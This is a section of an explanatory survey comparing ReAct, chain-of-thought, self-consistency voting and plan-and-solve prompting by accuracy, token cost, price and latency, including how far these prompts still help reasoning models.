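Two studies from 2026 show the drawbacks of the ReAct format when actions bring in almost no new information. In *Bridging the Reasoning Gap in Vietnamese with Small Language Models*, Bui, Do and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, 1,010 elementary maths problems in Vietnamese. Their ReAct prompt asked for thoughts, actions and observations, but there was no tool. An "action" was a step such as extracting the numbers from the problem, and the model wrote the observations itself, so its output was just a chain of thought with labels.

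Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, graded each solution from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity, logic and suitability for Vietnamese schools. The table gives the average grade before and after the researchers trained the model on 1,000 worked solutions translated into Vietnamese.

| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 2.58 | 4.07 |
| Chain of thought | 3.19 | 4.59 |
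| Vote over five chains of thought | 3.37 | 4.69 |
| ReAct format | 2.30 | 4.11 |

Before training, the ReAct format did worse than no reasoning prompt, partly because the model made formatting errors. After training, it did about as well as the plain question and half a point worse than chain of thought. Accuracy grades alone followed the same pattern, at 4.05 for ReAct, 4.10 for the plain question and 4.55 for chain of thought, so the gap isn't only due to presentation.

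Bui and colleagues call this a "cognitive tax", meaning that a small model has to use part of its limited capacity to follow the format. In one problem, a boy is 15 and was twice as old as his younger sibling last year, so the sibling is now 8. The model got this right with chain of thought, but its ReAct response broke down as it tried to follow the structure. The explanation is plausible, but the study doesn't measure capacity directly. The training examples were also ordinary worked solutions, which gave the model more practice with chain of thought than with the ReAct format.

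The other study, *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026), compared prompts for writing short Python programs on extended versions of two similar benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Its ReAct agent did have a tool, though not a very useful one, for checking whether its code was valid Python. Averaged over eight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, 59.6% of ReAct's programs passed all the tests, compared with 61.8% for a direct request and 63.9% for chain of thought. ReAct also used about 5,900 tokens per problem, more than eight times as many as chain of thought.

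A syntax checker could hardly have helped, because most of these models already wrote valid code nearly every time. Their remaining errors were mostly programs that ran but did the wrong thing, which a syntax check can't detect. A tool that ran the code on example inputs would have given the models new information, but Al Mamun and Uddin didn't include one.

Small models can have trouble with ReAct even when the tool is useful. In the original experiments, ReAct was the worst of the four prompts on HotpotQA for PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B, because they struggled to learn both reasoning and acting from a few demonstrations. Yao and colleagues then trained these models on 3,000 successful ReAct runs, and ReAct became the best of the four methods. Trained this way, PaLM-8B beat every prompt on PaLM-62B, and PaLM-62B beat every prompt on PaLM-540B. Training on the standard or chain-of-thought format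 helped much less, which Yao and colleagues attributed to the model memorising facts instead of learning how to find them. Developers now train models to use tools while they reason, which makes the demonstrations in the prompt less important.

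## What does each strategy cost, and which wins at the same budget?

Yao and colleagues compared a one-line answer, a vote over 21 chains of thought and a ReAct run by accuracy alone, although the vote and the ReAct run use many times as many tokens as the one-line answer. That is a poor basis for choosing between them, because ten simple attempts may cost no more than one elaborate one.

### The price of one question

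Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The cost of a call is

cost = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues list January 2026 prices for four models, and for each one, output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens. GPT-4o, for example, cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The ratio is six for GPT-5.4 mini, according to *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026).

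If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the total cost in input-token equivalents is the number of input tokens plus four times the number of output tokens. The lengths in this example are made up but realistic. The question is 200 tokens long. A direct answer takes 5 output tokens, a chain of thought 250, and a plan with its solution 350. Self-consistency uses ten chains of 250 tokens each. A ReAct agent starts from a 1,500-token prompt that contains its instructions, demonstrations and the question. In each of its five turns, the model writes 80 tokens and the tool returns 200.

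| Strategy | Input tokens | Output tokens | Input-token equivalents | 1,000 questions at GPT-4o's prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 200 | 5 | 220 | $0.55 |
| Chain of thought | 200 | 250 | 1,200 | $3.00 |
| Plan-and-solve | 200 | 350 | 1,600 | $4.00 |
| Vote over ten chains | 200 | 2,500 | 10,200 | $25.50 |
| ReAct, five turns | 10,300 | 400 | 11,900 | $29.75 |

Voting over ten chains costs 8.5 times as much as one chain when the provider offers parallel sampling, which processes the prompt once and generates several replies from it. Wang, Jain and colleagues count the input once in that case. Sending ten separate requests means paying for the question ten times, which brings the total to 12,000. The difference is larger with a long prompt. If worked examples made the prompt 1,500 tokens long, ten separate requests would use 15,000 input tokens, which would cost more than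 all the model's output.

Worked examples also increase the number of tokens a single chain uses. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) reports that a plain request for step-by-step reasoning achieved most of the gains of automatically optimised few-shot prompts while adding very few prompt tokens. The study counted only the extra prompt tokens, not the tokens generated in the chain.

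### Why a ReAct run costs so much to read

In the example, the ReAct agent writes only 400 tokens, fewer than two chains of thought. Input tokens make up 87% of its cost, because each turn is a new call to the model and the program has to send the whole history every time. The inputs to the five calls are 1,500, 1,780, 2,060, 2,340 and 2,620 tokens. Of these 10,300 tokens, 7,680 are text that the model has already processed in an earlier call.

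For a run of K turns with a starting prompt of P tokens, where the model writes w tokens and the tool returns r tokens per turn,

input tokens = K × P + (w + r) × K(K − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of turns. Ten turns would cost 30,800 input-token equivalents, about 2.6 times as much as five.

Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider keeps its intermediate results for text it has already processed and charges less when a new prompt begins with the same text. ReAct suits caching because each turn only adds text to the end of the prompt. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the example run would cost about 5,000 instead of 11,900. Caching hardly changes the cost of the vote, which comes almost entirely from output.

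Whether ReAct or the vote is cheaper therefore depends on the provider's prices. If an output token costs six times as much as an input token, the vote costs as much as 15,200 input tokens and the ReAct run as much as 12,700. They cost the same at a ratio of about 4.8. Many studies ignore price and add input and output tokens together, which gives 2,700 tokens for the vote and 10,700 for the ReAct run. This makes ReAct seem about four times as expensive, though the actual costs are similar.

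### Waiting time

The time for one call is roughly

time = reading time + (output tokens × time per output token) + tool time

where tool time is the wait for a search or a program to return. When each call needs the result of the one before, the times add up. Calls that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one.

Suppose a model reads 5,000 tokens a second and writes 50, and a search takes one second. A direct answer then takes about 0.1 seconds, a chain of thought takes 5, and a plan with its solution takes 7. The ReAct run takes about 14 seconds, with 2 for reading, 8 for writing and 4 for searching. Ten chains would take 50 seconds one after another. In parallel they take as long as the longest chain, which is 7 seconds if it has 350 tokens. The vote costs 8.5 times as much as a single chain but, run in parallel, takes about 1.4 times as long.

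Rules that stop sampling once the vote is settled give up some of this advantage, because the program must see some answers before deciding whether to request more. Sampling in small batches is a compromise. *ReSolve* (2026) describes a method that starts with four solutions and continues only if they disagree or one has no answer. It used 46% to 47% fewer tokens than a vote over eight samples, though the experiments didn't establish that it was more accurate.

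A ReAct agent can't run its turns in parallel when each search depends on the previous result. Long sequences of dependent calls help explain why the plan-and-execute agent described earlier could take 317 seconds to answer a question. A faster model doesn't always help much. In *PARTNR* (2024), a benchmark of household tasks in a simulator, a ReAct agent built on Llama-3.1-70B wrote 52 tokens per planning step at 11.43 tokens a second, or 4.55 seconds per step. A smaller model trained for the task took 0.53 seconds per step, but the average task still took 25.3 minutes, down from 36.0, because the simulation and the simulated human partner were no faster.

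Tokens and time can also grow at different rates. Rezaeian and colleagues compared ReAct with their agent that plans first and has a second call check the plan. For GPT-5.4, planning and checking added about 14% to the tokens and 46% to the time. For GPT-4.1, they added 27% to the tokens and 20% to the time. (Switching on a model's built-in reasoning raises both much more, with 10 to 14 times the output tokens and 4 to 6 times the wait in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025).)

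### Plain voting as the baseline

A fair comparison gives every strategy the same budget. Wang, Jain and colleagues ran such a comparison in 2024, mainly on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models. They allowed each method up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, on 100 questions from each of five datasets. The baseline was self-consistency, which uses any extra budget to generate more chains of thought.

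Wang, Jain and colleagues also tested plan-and-solve with voting. Plans make each response longer, so the same budget allows fewer votes. In the worked example, 2,500 output tokens are enough for ten plain chains but only seven plans with solutions. With GPT-3.5, voting over plain chains did better than voting over plan-and-solve responses on most of the datasets. The exception was HotpotQA, where plan-and-solve with voting won. They conclude that most of the published gains from plan-and-solve and similar prompts came from the extra tokens.

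With 100 questions per dataset, a score near 50% could be off by about 10 points, so small differences mean little. The ranking also changed somewhat with the model. In tests on four other models, including Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B, there were more cases where another prompt scored higher than plain chain of thought after voting.

Methods did worse if their later attempts read the earlier ones. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. Six copies in three rounds make 18 calls. The first round is the same as a vote over six chains, but from the second round on, accuracy rose more slowly than it did for a vote with the same budget. The answers also became more alike with each round, which reduces the variety that voting needs. Each round uses more tokens than the last because every copy has to read the whole discussion.

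Which strategy wins can depend on whether researchers measure the budget in calls or tokens. To show this, Wang, Jain and colleagues designed a strategy that puts four solutions in each reply. It seemed to beat self-consistency on MATH when they counted calls, but never when they counted tokens.

More structure did win on one task, the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Tree of Thoughts, in which the model proposes several next steps, scores them and continues from the best, solved 74 of 100 puzzles with GPT-4. Taking the most common answer among 100 ordinary chains of thought solved only 17. Tree of Thoughts cost about $160 for the 100 puzzles at 2023 prices, but the other methods stopped improving too early to catch up with a larger budget.

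Better ways of counting votes have also made the baseline harder to beat. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) compares voting methods at fixed budgets of 250,000, one million and five million tokens. In one example, a weighted vote matched the accuracy of an ordinary vote with about 1/21 as many tokens. The advantage was largest on the hardest problems and smaller on the 2025 AIME, where an ordinary vote already did well.

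### Revising, repeating or merging a ReAct run

When each vote is a whole ReAct run, every extra vote repeats the searches and the re-reading. *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) measured how a larger budget affects results in that case. The study used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with its built-in reasoning switched off. The agent could search Wikipedia on HotpotQA and FEVER and use a calculator on GSM8K. Simhadri ran each method three times on 500 questions each from HotpotQA and FEVER and 1,015 from GSM8K.

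The revision method adds one call that reads the finished run and corrects the answer if necessary, without using the tools again. The voting method takes the most common answer from three runs. The merging method makes three ReAct runs, and an extra call reads all three and writes a final answer. Simhadri calls this method "CoT-SC", the usual abbreviation for self-consistency, but it doesn't vote and its samples aren't plain chains of thought. Each cell gives accuracy and the average number of tokens per question, counting input and output tokens equally.

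| Method | GSM8K | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ReAct run | 75.7%, 3,720 | 38.3%, 9,162 | 62.2%, 3,508 |
| One run and a revision | 85.9%, 4,752 | 39.2%, 12,399 | 63.7%, 5,996 |
| Vote over three runs | 79.2%, 11,434 | 44.4%, 27,846 | 63.3%, 10,752 |
| Three runs merged | 87.7%, 13,945 | 42.8%, 35,398 | 66.7%, 15,037 |

Simhadri gives a call count for only one set of HotpotQA runs, which averaged about 4.3 calls. That works out to about 2,100 tokens per call, the same as in the worked example.

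Dividing the extra tokens per question by the points gained over one ReAct run gives a price per added point.

| Method | GSM8K | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run and a revision | 100 | 3,600 | 1,700 |
| Vote over three runs | 2,200 | 3,100 | 6,600 |
| Three runs merged | 850 | 5,900 | 2,600 |

If a method uses 100 extra tokens per question for each point of accuracy it gains, it uses about 10,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer, since one point is one question in a hundred. On GSM8K, revising one run gains by far the most accuracy per extra token. Merging three runs is 1.8 points more accurate than revising one, but it uses 9,193 more tokens per question. That is about 5,100 tokens per question for each additional point, or half a million tokens for each additional right answer.

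On HotpotQA, merging nearly quadruples the tokens and adds 4.5 points. Simhadri read some of the failed runs and found that the agent often repeated searches without finding the fact it needed, or made up a result. A new run tends to fail in the same way. On GSM8K, most errors were slips in calculation or reasoning, which another call can correct using information already in the prompt.

The cost estimates for HotpotQA and FEVER are rough. Across the three repetitions on HotpotQA, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for a single ReAct run and 4.2 points for the merged runs, so the whole gain could be due to chance. The GSM8K scores varied much less.

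GSM8K is a poor test of ReAct, though, since its problems contain every number the model needs. A single ReAct run got 75.7%, while Qwen-2.5-7B, a much smaller model, gets 91% with an ordinary chain of thought. Simhadri didn't test a plain chain of thought, which might have beaten every result in the table with a few hundred tokens. The revision call may have helped so much simply because it let the model solve the problem again without the ReAct format.

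### A retry loop that stops at the right answer

Simhadri's highest scores on HotpotQA (46.0%) and FEVER (78.4%) came from Reflexion, in which the agent criticises its failed run and tries again. Reflexion used about five times as many tokens as one run. However, the program checked each of up to seven attempts against the correct answer and stopped at the first match. Simhadri points out that the correct answer isn't available in real use.

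Under this rule, a program that guesses at random among FEVER's three labels and stops when it is right would score 94% within seven attempts. Wang, Jain and colleagues had already found that Reflexion beat self-consistency by a wide margin when it could use the correct answers to decide when to stop, but did worse than self-consistency when GPT-4 had to judge its own answers.

The token counts are also too low, because a real agent wouldn't know that it could stop. Token use varied widely between questions. In one of the three sets of runs, Reflexion used an average of 47,747 tokens per HotpotQA question but a median of 20,696. The ten questions that used the most tokens took up to 197,386 each, and the agent got all of them wrong. Any retry loop therefore needs a limit on the tokens it can use on one question.

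Simhadri also plotted accuracy against a total token budget, but added up the questions starting with those that used the fewest tokens, an order known only after running them. No method had to work within a limit while it ran.

### The same four strategies on newer models

*Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared direct requests, chain of thought, ReAct and a plan-and-execute agent on four models, with the same tools for both agents. It didn't match the budgets or include voting. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on five of the ten benchmarks. GAIA has questions that require web search or other tools, and SEAL has questions about recent events.

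| Benchmark | Direct request | Chain of thought | ReAct | Plan-and-execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88% | 89% | 89% | 83% |
| MATH-500 | 86% | 84% | 80% | 75% |
| HotpotQA | 62% | 58% | 70% | 69% |
| GAIA | 28% | 40% | 72% | 68% |
| SEAL | 16% | 34% | 28% | 48% |
| Tokens, compared with a direct request | 1.0 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 6.9 |

GPT-5 reasons before it replies even when asked for a direct answer, which probably explains why asking for a chain of thought added so few tokens.

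ReAct's 44-point gain on GAIA clearly justifies using four times the tokens. With the same increase in tokens, it gained one point on MMLU and lost six on MATH-500. GAIA and SEAL have only 50 questions each, so differences of a few points there could be due to chance.

One GAIA question asks for the first name of the character that a certain Polish actor played in a television series. GPT-5 guessed wrong without tools, using 5,192 tokens, while ReAct found the right name with seven tool calls and 21,248 tokens. On a very hard problem about braid groups, a topic in topology, every strategy gave the same wrong answer. The direct request used 5,300 tokens, ReAct 86,430 and the plan-and-execute agent 103,027.

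Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small program, a router, to choose a strategy for each question. For GPT-5, it used about 7,000 tokens per question, compared with 3,500 for a direct request and 14,000 for ReAct. It got 64.2% on 229 questions held out from training, compared with 62.4% for the best single strategy. The difference is about four questions, so the saving in tokens is better established than the gain in accuracy. Some of the other models' scores are odd. Gemini 3 Flash got 82% on MATH-500 with a direct request and 12% with ReAct, a drop so large that I suspect the answer format more than the reasoning.

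Using an agent can also lower accuracy. On the puzzles that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used, ReAct agents carried out the solution one action at a time and used about 25,600 tokens, 17 times as many as a direct request. GPT-4o solved only 40.0% of the puzzles this way, 17.5 percentage points fewer than with a direct request. The rules were harsh, since one impossible action ended the run, but the agents could check the state of the puzzle before any move and did so before only 6.4% of their actions. The tools gave them no facts that the direct request lacked.

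### A budget that the program can't exceed

Nolasque and colleagues enforced a hard token limit while the programs ran. They weighted tokens by price, counting an input token as 0.17 of an output token, and tried 14 budgets from 250 to 42,000 output-token equivalents. They tested GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions about companies' financial reports.

One system retrieved passages and answered in a single call. The other planned its searches, wrote an answer, ran a program to check the citations and arithmetic, and tried again if the check failed and budget remained.

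| Budget | Single call | Plan, answer and check |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24% |
| 42,000 | about 40% | about 44% |

At 1,000, the planning call left almost none of the budget for an answer. From 1,500 upwards, the planning system stayed 3 to 5 points ahead. Nolasque and colleagues chose questions that need at least two calculations, so the threshold may differ for easier ones.

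The systems had equal token budgets, but the single-call system always wrote one answer of at most 256 tokens and could use a larger budget only to read more passages. With a budget of 42,000 tokens, it could have written dozens of answers and voted among them. The study therefore shows the budget at which a plan and a check become feasible, but not whether they beat voting at the same budget. It also doesn't separate the benefit of the plan from that of the check.

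### One score for accuracy and cost

McDonald, Colosimo and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Afford The Perfect Prompt?*, proposed the Economical Prompting Index, which combines accuracy and tokens in one number:

EPI = A × e^(−C × T)

A is the accuracy as a fraction, T is the total number of input and output tokens per question, and C is a weight for how much the user cares about cost. When C is 0, the index equals the accuracy. McDonald and colleagues suggest setting C to 0.00025 for slight concern, 0.0005 for moderate concern and up to 0.002 for major concern.

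In tests of ten models from 2024 and earlier, the formula gives an average GSM8K accuracy of 86% with a standard prompt (218 tokens), 89% with a chain of thought (257 tokens) and 95% with a vote over three chains (773 tokens).

| Cost concern C | Standard prompt | Chain of thought | Vote over three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 0.00025 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| 0.0005 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
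| 0.002 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The vote wins only when C is below about 0.00013. Chain of thought wins from there to about 0.0009, and the standard prompt wins above that. Models given the standard prompt probably still write out much of their reasoning rather than answering directly, since they score 86% with 218 tokens.

The reported accuracy of voting is probably too high. On a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, three-chain voting raised accuracy from 60% to 76%. Suppose the right answer has probability p on a question and the program breaks ties at random. The most common answer among three independent samples is then right at most p + p²(1 − p) of the time. The gain, p²(1 − p), is at most 14.8 points, and it reaches that only if p is two thirds on every question and the wrong answers never match. Something besides voting must therefore have contributed to the 16-point gain,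 such as a difference in settings or scoring, or chance. Correcting for this would strengthen McDonald and colleagues' conclusion that voting is poor value when tokens matter.

The index has weaknesses as a guide to spending. It treats input and output tokens alike, as McDonald and colleagues acknowledge, and C has no natural unit. It is also unsuitable for agents. The ReAct run in the worked example used 10,700 tokens, so at "moderate" concern it would score below 0.005 even if it were always right.

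A simpler comparison is between what an additional right answer costs and what it is worth. McDonald and colleagues describe a company that answers a million customer queries a day with GPT-4, at $45 per million tokens. Dropping the chain of thought saves 120 tokens per query and lowers accuracy from 89% to 86%. By those figures, the company saves $5,400 a day and gives 30,000 more wrong answers, a saving of 18 cents per additional wrong answer. (McDonald and colleagues put the saving at $134,700 a year, but their own figures give almost $2 million.) A company that loses more than 18 cents on a wrong answer should keep the chain of thought.

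### Comparisons that nobody seems to have run

No published test seems to compare all four strategies on one current model at the same price. *Explore-Execute Chain* (2025) comes close, comparing a single chain, votes over 4 to 32 chains and a ReAct-style baseline. But that baseline mixes reasoning with self-correction instead of looking anything up, and plan-and-solve isn't among the full-chain baselines.

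The tests of plan-and-solve against plain voting at matched budgets date from 2024. Simhadri tests voting over ReAct runs but includes no plain chains, while Zhou and colleagues test plain chains and ReAct but not voting. Nobody seems to have compared the strategies at equal waiting time either. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) note in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute* that work on dividing up a computing budget has largely ignored latency and counted only tokens. Matching by time would favour voting, which can run in parallel, and matching by price with caching would favour ReAct.

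The most useful missing test would compare ReAct with voting over plain chains at equal cost on questions that need facts. The closest evidence is still the 2022 comparison by Yao and colleagues, in which the vote over 21 chains won on HotpotQA and nearly tied on FEVER. Chains of thought for such questions are a few sentences long. If they average 60 tokens and the prompt is 1,500 tokens, 21 of them cost about 6,500 input-token equivalents, a little more than half the price of the five-turn ReAct run without caching. With caching, the ReAct run would be cheaper.

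## Do these prompts still help models trained to reason?

Most experiments on the four strategies used models that wrote out their reasoning only when prompted to, or only some of the time. The leading models of late 2026 reason before answering hard questions regardless of the prompt, so "Let's think step by step" is an instruction to do something they already do. Voting still raises their accuracy, though often by only about a point. Looking things up helps them as much as it helped earlier models, but developers now train the ReAct loop into the model.

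### How training replaced the prompt

Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and code with tests. The model writes many long chains of thought for each problem, and training makes it more likely to write chains like those that reached correct answers. Habits such as checking a result or abandoning a dead end become more common because they lead to right answers more often, so nobody has to define a good chain. Eventually the model writes a long chain for any hard question, even without being told to. It also comes to depend on the chain. When He and colleagues erased the chains of four open reasoning models, accuracy on MATH-500 fell by more than 50 points.

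OpenAI changed its prompting advice with o1. The model's documentation told users to avoid chain-of-thought prompts because o1 already reasons internally, VentureBeat reported. For later models in the series, OpenAI named "think step by step" as a phrase to avoid, according to The Decoder.

### Which models reason by default, and how much

OpenAI and Anthropic let users choose how much a model reasons. On their strongest models, users can't switch reasoning off.

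| Model | Can the user switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Only the reasoning before the reply, and not at the two highest effort levels |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |

The OpenAI entries come from its reasoning documentation and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, and the Claude entries from Anthropic's *Thinking*.

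The main control is an effort setting. OpenAI offers seven levels (none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max), though each model accepts only some of them. It suggests low for work that needs some planning or searching but has to be quick, medium for most tasks, and high for hard debugging and complex reasoning. It recommends xhigh only when a customer's own tests show a clear benefit.

Effort influences how much the model tends to reason but doesn't set a token budget, so the amount still varies with the question. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude models may skip reasoning on simple requests and that no effort level guarantees reasoning every time. Claude Fable 5.2 comes closest, reasoning before almost every reply at high effort and above. To set a hard limit, the customer has to cap the total output, which includes both the reasoning and the answer.

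OpenAI and Anthropic bill the whole chain of thought as output tokens, but OpenAI hides the chain and Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model.

OpenAI and Anthropic now favour prompts that state goals over prompts that prescribe procedures. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends describing the desired result and avoiding "step-by-step process guidance unless the exact path matters". If Claude Sonnet 5 reasons too shallowly, Anthropic recommends raising the effort level before trying to fix the problem with a prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* keeps manual chain-of-thought prompting as a fallback for when reasoning is off. Anthropic also warns that several newer models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, may refuse a request to write out their reasoning in the reply.

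A prompt can still change how much some models reason. Anthropic says that adding "Please think hard before responding" encourages reasoning on that message. Asking for less reasoning is less reliable. In Anthropic's tests, "Answer directly without deliberating" didn't stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above. These recommendations come from the models' makers, mostly without published figures.

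### The Wharton tests

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Generative AI Lab ran an independent test, reported in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and asked each model every question 25 times under each prompt. One prompt told the model to "Answer directly without any explanation or thinking", and another to "Think step by step". The table gives the change in average accuracy from the first to the second.

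| Model | Built-in reasoning | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | +4.4 points (not statistically significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 points |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 points |

The gains for reasoning models are small, probably because these models reasoned under both the step-by-step prompt and the prompt to answer directly. Telling a model to answer directly shortens the visible reply but doesn't necessarily stop the hidden reasoning. The step-by-step prompt still made requests to reasoning models take 20% to 80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds. For the other models it added 5 to 15 seconds, or 35% to 600%.

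Even the gains for the older models depend on the baseline. In a third condition, Meincke and colleagues gave no instruction about reasoning or answer format, and many of the models wrote out some reasoning anyway. Telling these models to answer directly can therefore lower their accuracy, and part of the measured gain comes from reversing that loss.

The researchers also counted how many questions each model got right all 25 times. By this stricter measure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10.1 points from the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o didn't change significantly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, lost 13.1 points.

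A model can improve on average while becoming less consistent. Suppose a model gets an easy question right every time and a hard one 20% of the time. With written reasoning, it gets the easy one right 97% of the time and the hard one 50%. Its average rises from 60% to 73.5%, but its chance of getting the easy question right 25 times in a row falls from 100% to 0.97²⁵, or about 47%, and it still almost never gets the hard one right all 25 times. The average is the more useful measure for someone who asks each question once, but a company that needs the same right answer every day should look at the chance of being right every time.

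The researchers also counted a question as right if the model answered it correctly in more than half of its 25 attempts, which is close to taking a vote. On this measure, the step-by-step prompt raised o4-mini's score by 5.6 points, the only significant gain for a reasoning model at any threshold.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and one benchmark of science questions can't represent every task, but the result for reasoning models agrees with their makers' advice.

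*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) lists a much larger loss for chain of thought with o1-preview, a 36.3% drop in accuracy. That figure is the gap between o1-preview and GPT-4o on the letter-string task of Liu and colleagues, so it doesn't measure the effect of a chain-of-thought prompt on a reasoning model.

### Does voting still pay?

Voting corrects errors that vary between samples, and reasoning changes both how many errors a model makes and how much they vary. Althoubi (2026) measured both effects in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. The study compared the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters with reasoning on and off. It also tested two Olmo 3 models that reason and two Gemma 3 models that don't. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times.

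To see whether wrong answers agree with one another, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers to the same question match:

C = Σ_a n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of wrong answers and n_a is the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If four of eight attempts are wrong and three of those give 12 while one gives 15, C is (3 × 2)/(4 × 3), or 0.5. The higher C is, the more easily a wrong answer can win a vote.

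Reasoning raised C for both Qwen3 models on all five benchmarks. For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, C rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Part of the increase could have come from a difference in the questions measured, because a model gets fewer questions wrong when it reasons, and those are probably the harder ones. But C was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons Althoubi could make using only questions where the model made at least two errors in both modes.

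That should make voting less useful, but reasoning also leaves fewer questions where the vote is in doubt. Averaged over the ten comparisons, the share of questions that a Qwen3 model got right in fewer than half of its attempts fell from 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on.

On MATH-500, voting over eight answers instead of giving one raised accuracy by an average of 1.1 points for the four reasoning models and 3.5 points for the four that didn't reason. But the reasoning models started at 95% to 96% and the others at 84% to 90%, and voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, where the models had more room to improve, voting removed 16% of the errors for the reasoning models and 9% for the others.

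So voting works about as well as before in relative terms, and possibly better, but each extra right answer can take hundreds of extra chains. Seven additional chains per question add up to 700 per hundred questions, so a gain of 1.1 points takes about 640 extra chains for each additional right answer, compared with 200 for a gain of 3.5 points. Chains from reasoning models also tend to be longer.

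Voting is riskier on hard questions where the most common answer is wrong. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Althoubi, 2026) compares the expected accuracy of one answer with that of a majority vote over 64 answers. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the GPQA Diamond questions for the two models studied. The overall score can still rise, because a question that a model rarely gets right has little accuracy to lose. Reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The share of GPQA Diamond questions that Qwen3-8B got right in fewer than half of its attempts was 47.0% with reasoning off and 33.9% with reasoning on.

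Althoubi also tried seven ways of weighting the votes by signs of confidence, such as the probability of the answer or the length of the chain. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none of the 280 combinations did significantly better than a plain vote after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, a high probability on the answer token tended to accompany right answers when reasoning was off and wrong answers when it was on. One possible reason is that the answer is already fixed by the end of the chain, and the final probability reflects that.

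More reasoning by the same model also does little once there are enough votes. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, gave three open reasoning models 150 problems from recent mathematics competitions. A vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time, so even a perfect method of choosing among them could add only 9.3 percentage points. They didn't report the accuracy of a single answer, so we can't tell how much voting improved on it.

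They then generated eight more answers and replaced the winner of the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer. The table gives results per 100 cases when at least six had to agree.

| Source of the eight extra answers | Effect on the vote |
|---|---|
| More reasoning by the same model | Very few changes |
| Programs written by the same model, then run | 2.6 wrong answers corrected, no right answers spoiled |

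Running programs may have helped by doing the arithmetic exactly, but Ma and Zhang didn't isolate the cause. They also found that adding a stronger model's answers to the weakest model's vote did worse than voting over eight answers from the stronger model alone. It makes sense to try a better model before using a complicated vote with a weak one.

All of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. With OpenAI's reasoning models, developers have less control over sampling because they must omit the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, but they can still send the same question several times and count the answers. OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode for difficult tasks, which does more work per answer, and charges for all of that work. It describes the mode only in general terms, so it isn't clear whether the mode uses voting.

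### Does an instruction to plan help?

Reasoning models often plan within their chain, so asking for a plan may again be redundant. Direct experimental evidence is limited. Struppek and colleagues' null result for plan-and-solve comes from a single model family, Qwen3.

Model makers warn more about plans written by the user. Anthropic says that a general prompt such as "think thoroughly" often produces better reasoning than a hand-written list of steps, because the model's own approach is frequently better than one a person would prescribe. OpenAI advises leaving out step-by-step guidance for the same reason. Plan-and-solve asks the model to choose the steps, so these warnings aren't evidence that it does harm. Neither company gives accuracy figures with this advice.

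Asking for a plan can also make an agent stop too early. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification, and suggests prompting it not to stop after proposing a plan. A user who wants the task finished should ask for the result as well as the plan.

Written plans are still useful for tasks too long to fit in one context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), because they store information the model would otherwise lose. Anthropic recommends using the first window to set up tests and a to-do list, and later windows to work through the list. It also recommends a separate call for each stage when a developer needs to inspect intermediate results or enforce a fixed order. These needs are the main remaining reason to use a plan-and-execute agent.

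### ReAct as a trained habit

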